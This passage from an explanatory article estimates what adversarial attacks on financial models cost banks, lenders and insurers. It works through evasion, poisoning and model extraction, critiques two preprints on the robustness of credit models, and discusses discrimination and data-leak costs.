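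| **Expected annual loss** | **£994,000** | **£120,000** | **£85,000** |

For evasion, the example assumes that a fifth of the 1,882 thefts succeeded because the thief had adapted to the detector, for instance by retrying with a smaller amount. Each account counts as one theft, however many transfers the thief made from it.

The poisoner is an insider who relabels one type of fraud as genuine. After the next retraining, his accomplices steal from 20 accounts a day for 100 days. Assuming 100 days favors the attacker, because the bank normally has about five such thefts a day and would probably notice a rise to 25 much sooner.

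Copying the detector costs the bank nothing by itself. The extraction column shows the loss if a gang uses its copy to get 300 extra frauds through, which is also evasion. A bank that adds up the columns has to avoid counting those frauds twice.

Evasion costs about eight times as much as poisoning in this example, but two changes would each reverse the order:

- **More frequent poisoning.** If it happened once every six years instead of once every 50, it would cost slightly more than evasion.
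- **Fewer thieves who adapt.** If only 45 of the 1,882 thefts (2.4%) depended on evading the detector, evasion would cost slightly less than poisoning.

The second change is more plausible than it may seem, because banks' records rarely show whether a thief adapted to the detector. But the example leaves out card fraud, which would probably add a good deal to the cost of evasion.

The order of poisoning and extraction is much less certain. Extraction would move into second place if it happened once every seven years instead of once every ten. It would also rank second for a vendor of fraud scores if the vendor lost a client worth £2 million a year because someone copied its model.

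If the bank bore only 15% of the losses, as EU payment firms did for credit transfers in 2024, the three annual figures would fall to about £197,000, £35,000 and £21,000. Their order would stay the same, and so would the total amount stolen, but the bank would have far less reason to spend money on preventing the thefts.

The averages also don't show how uneven the losses are. The bank loses roughly the same amount to evasion every year and can budget for it. At the assumed rate, it has an 18% chance of at least one poisoning attack in ten years, and each attack would cost about £6 million.

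### Losses on loans

When an attacker gets a loan by deceiving the model, the lender doesn't necessarily lose the money. The usual formula for a lender's expected loss on a loan is

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting, would owe £10,000 at that point (the "exposure at default"), and the lender would fail to recover 60% of the debt (the "loss given default"). The lender's expected loss is £1,200. If the applicant overstates his income and the model puts his chance of default at 5%, the lender sets an interest rate that covers an expected loss of only £300, so the lie costs the lender £900 on average.

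If 100 such applicants a year succeed, the lender loses £90,000. Robustness experiments such as FraudBench don't measure how many applicants lie, so the lender can't use them to estimate that number.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, a preprint by independent researcher Samruddhi Baviskar dated December 2025, tries to estimate how much money a model's errors cost. When she attacked a credit model with PGD, its AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, a drop of about 10.6% according to the paper. Random ranking scores 0.5, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units.

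That 5% is probably a rise in the model's own estimate of losses, not money a lender would lose. The paper adds up expected losses over the whole portfolio, and altering an application doesn't change whether the applicant will default. The attack tried to cause errors in either direction, so it also made good borrowers look risky, and most borrowers are good. People who lie to get loans try to look less risky. If many of them succeeded, the lender's estimate of its losses would fall while its actual losses rose.

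The experiment has other limits. It used one small neural network with two hidden layers and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, and the paper doesn't name the data set. The abstract says adversarial training recovered a "substantial" part of the lost performance, but the AUC under attack rose only from 0.658 to 0.666, about a tenth of the loss.

The paper's formula for the best decision threshold also appears to be upside down. Let *c*_FP be the cost of a false alarm, *c*_FN the cost of a missed bad case and *p* the probability that a case is bad. Flagging the case costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *c*_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

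*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

The paper prints *c*_FN in the numerator instead. If a false alarm costs £10 and a missed fraud £990, the bank should flag every payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The printed formula gives a threshold of 99%, which would let almost every fraud through. The mistake may not have affected the results, because the software found its thresholds by trying many values.

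### Are models easier to fool in a downturn?

A lender would suffer more from attacks in a recession if its models were also easier to fool then. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested this on Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015. One model was trained on loans made when the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move, was below 15, and another on loans made when it was above 20. The same attack lowered the AUC by 0.045 in calm periods and 0.088 in stressed ones, almost twice as much.

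The evidence is weak. Both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, meaning they rated every defaulter as riskier than every borrower who repaid. Nobody can predict default that well from a loan application. The data probably included something recorded after the outcome, such as the amount repaid. If so, the experiment is a poor guide to models that lenders could use.

Another result doesn't fit the paper's description. The paper reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of loans in the calm period missed only 2.9% of defaulters. But 17.4% of all loans in that period defaulted, so flagging 10% must miss at least 42% of defaulters.

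The financial losses didn't follow the same pattern either. Expected loss per loan rose by 212.5% in the calm period and 197.8% in the stressed one. Baviskar acknowledges that the VIX measures only one aspect of economic stress. The United States wasn't in recession in either year, and default rates in the two groups were nearly the same.

A downturn can make a lie cost the lender more, even if the model is no easier to fool. Suppose the applicant who looked like a 5% risk now has a 30% chance of default instead of 20%, and the lender would lose 70% of the debt instead of 60%. The lender's expected loss rises from £1,200 to £2,100, so the cost of the lie rises from £900 to £1,800.

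### Insurance losses

One false injury claim of £500,000 costs an insurer as much as about 180 average stolen transfers cost a bank. If an insurer pays such a claim once every five years, its expected annual loss is £100,000, but it loses nothing in most years, so a year without a loss is almost no evidence that its defences work. Large claims get more human attention, so a fraudster has to fool people as well as a model, and a reinsurer may pay part of the loss.

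Pricing errors take longer to discover. Suppose a poisoned model leads an insurer to charge 20,000 drivers £500 each a year when their claims and expenses average £550. The insurer loses £1 million a year. It may notice within a year if most of the claims are for dented cars, but serious injury claims can take years to settle. If the error goes unnoticed for three years, the insurer loses £3 million, and probably more, because the low price attracts similar drivers.

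If a price is wrong because the driver lied, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim, but it has to pay if somebody poisoned the model, because the driver answered truthfully. Extraction does less damage per customer. If a rival uses copied prices to win 2,000 drivers who each bring in £40 of profit a year, the insurer loses £80,000 a year until it changes its prices.

Insurers pay these losses first, but honest policyholders eventually bear much of the cost through higher premiums.

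### Discrimination and leaks

Some attacks are expensive even though no money is stolen. If someone corrupts a lending model so that it refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, almost all of the bank's cost comes from responding to the attack, *c*. Reviewing 20,000 past refusals at an assumed £50 each would cost £1 million, and paying £500 to each of 1,000 wrongly refused applicants would add £500,000. In Britain, a lender can break equality law without intending to discriminate, so having been attacked may not be a defence.

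A firm's reputation can suffer even if it did nothing unlawful. In November 2019, customers complained publicly that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated for more than a year and found no unlawful discrimination. An attacker who could make a model's decisions look biased might provoke similar complaints and a similar investigation, though no attacker was involved in this case.

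The cost of a leaked model depends on what it reveals. A copied scorecard does mainly commercial harm. A model that reveals who was in its training data could lead to a data protection case, with fines under EU law of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For comparison, Capital One's 2019 breach led to an $80 million fine from a US bank regulator and a $190 million settlement with customers, or about $2.50 for each of the 106 million people affected. Most leaked models would probably cost far less, because the Capital One intruder copied the records themselves.
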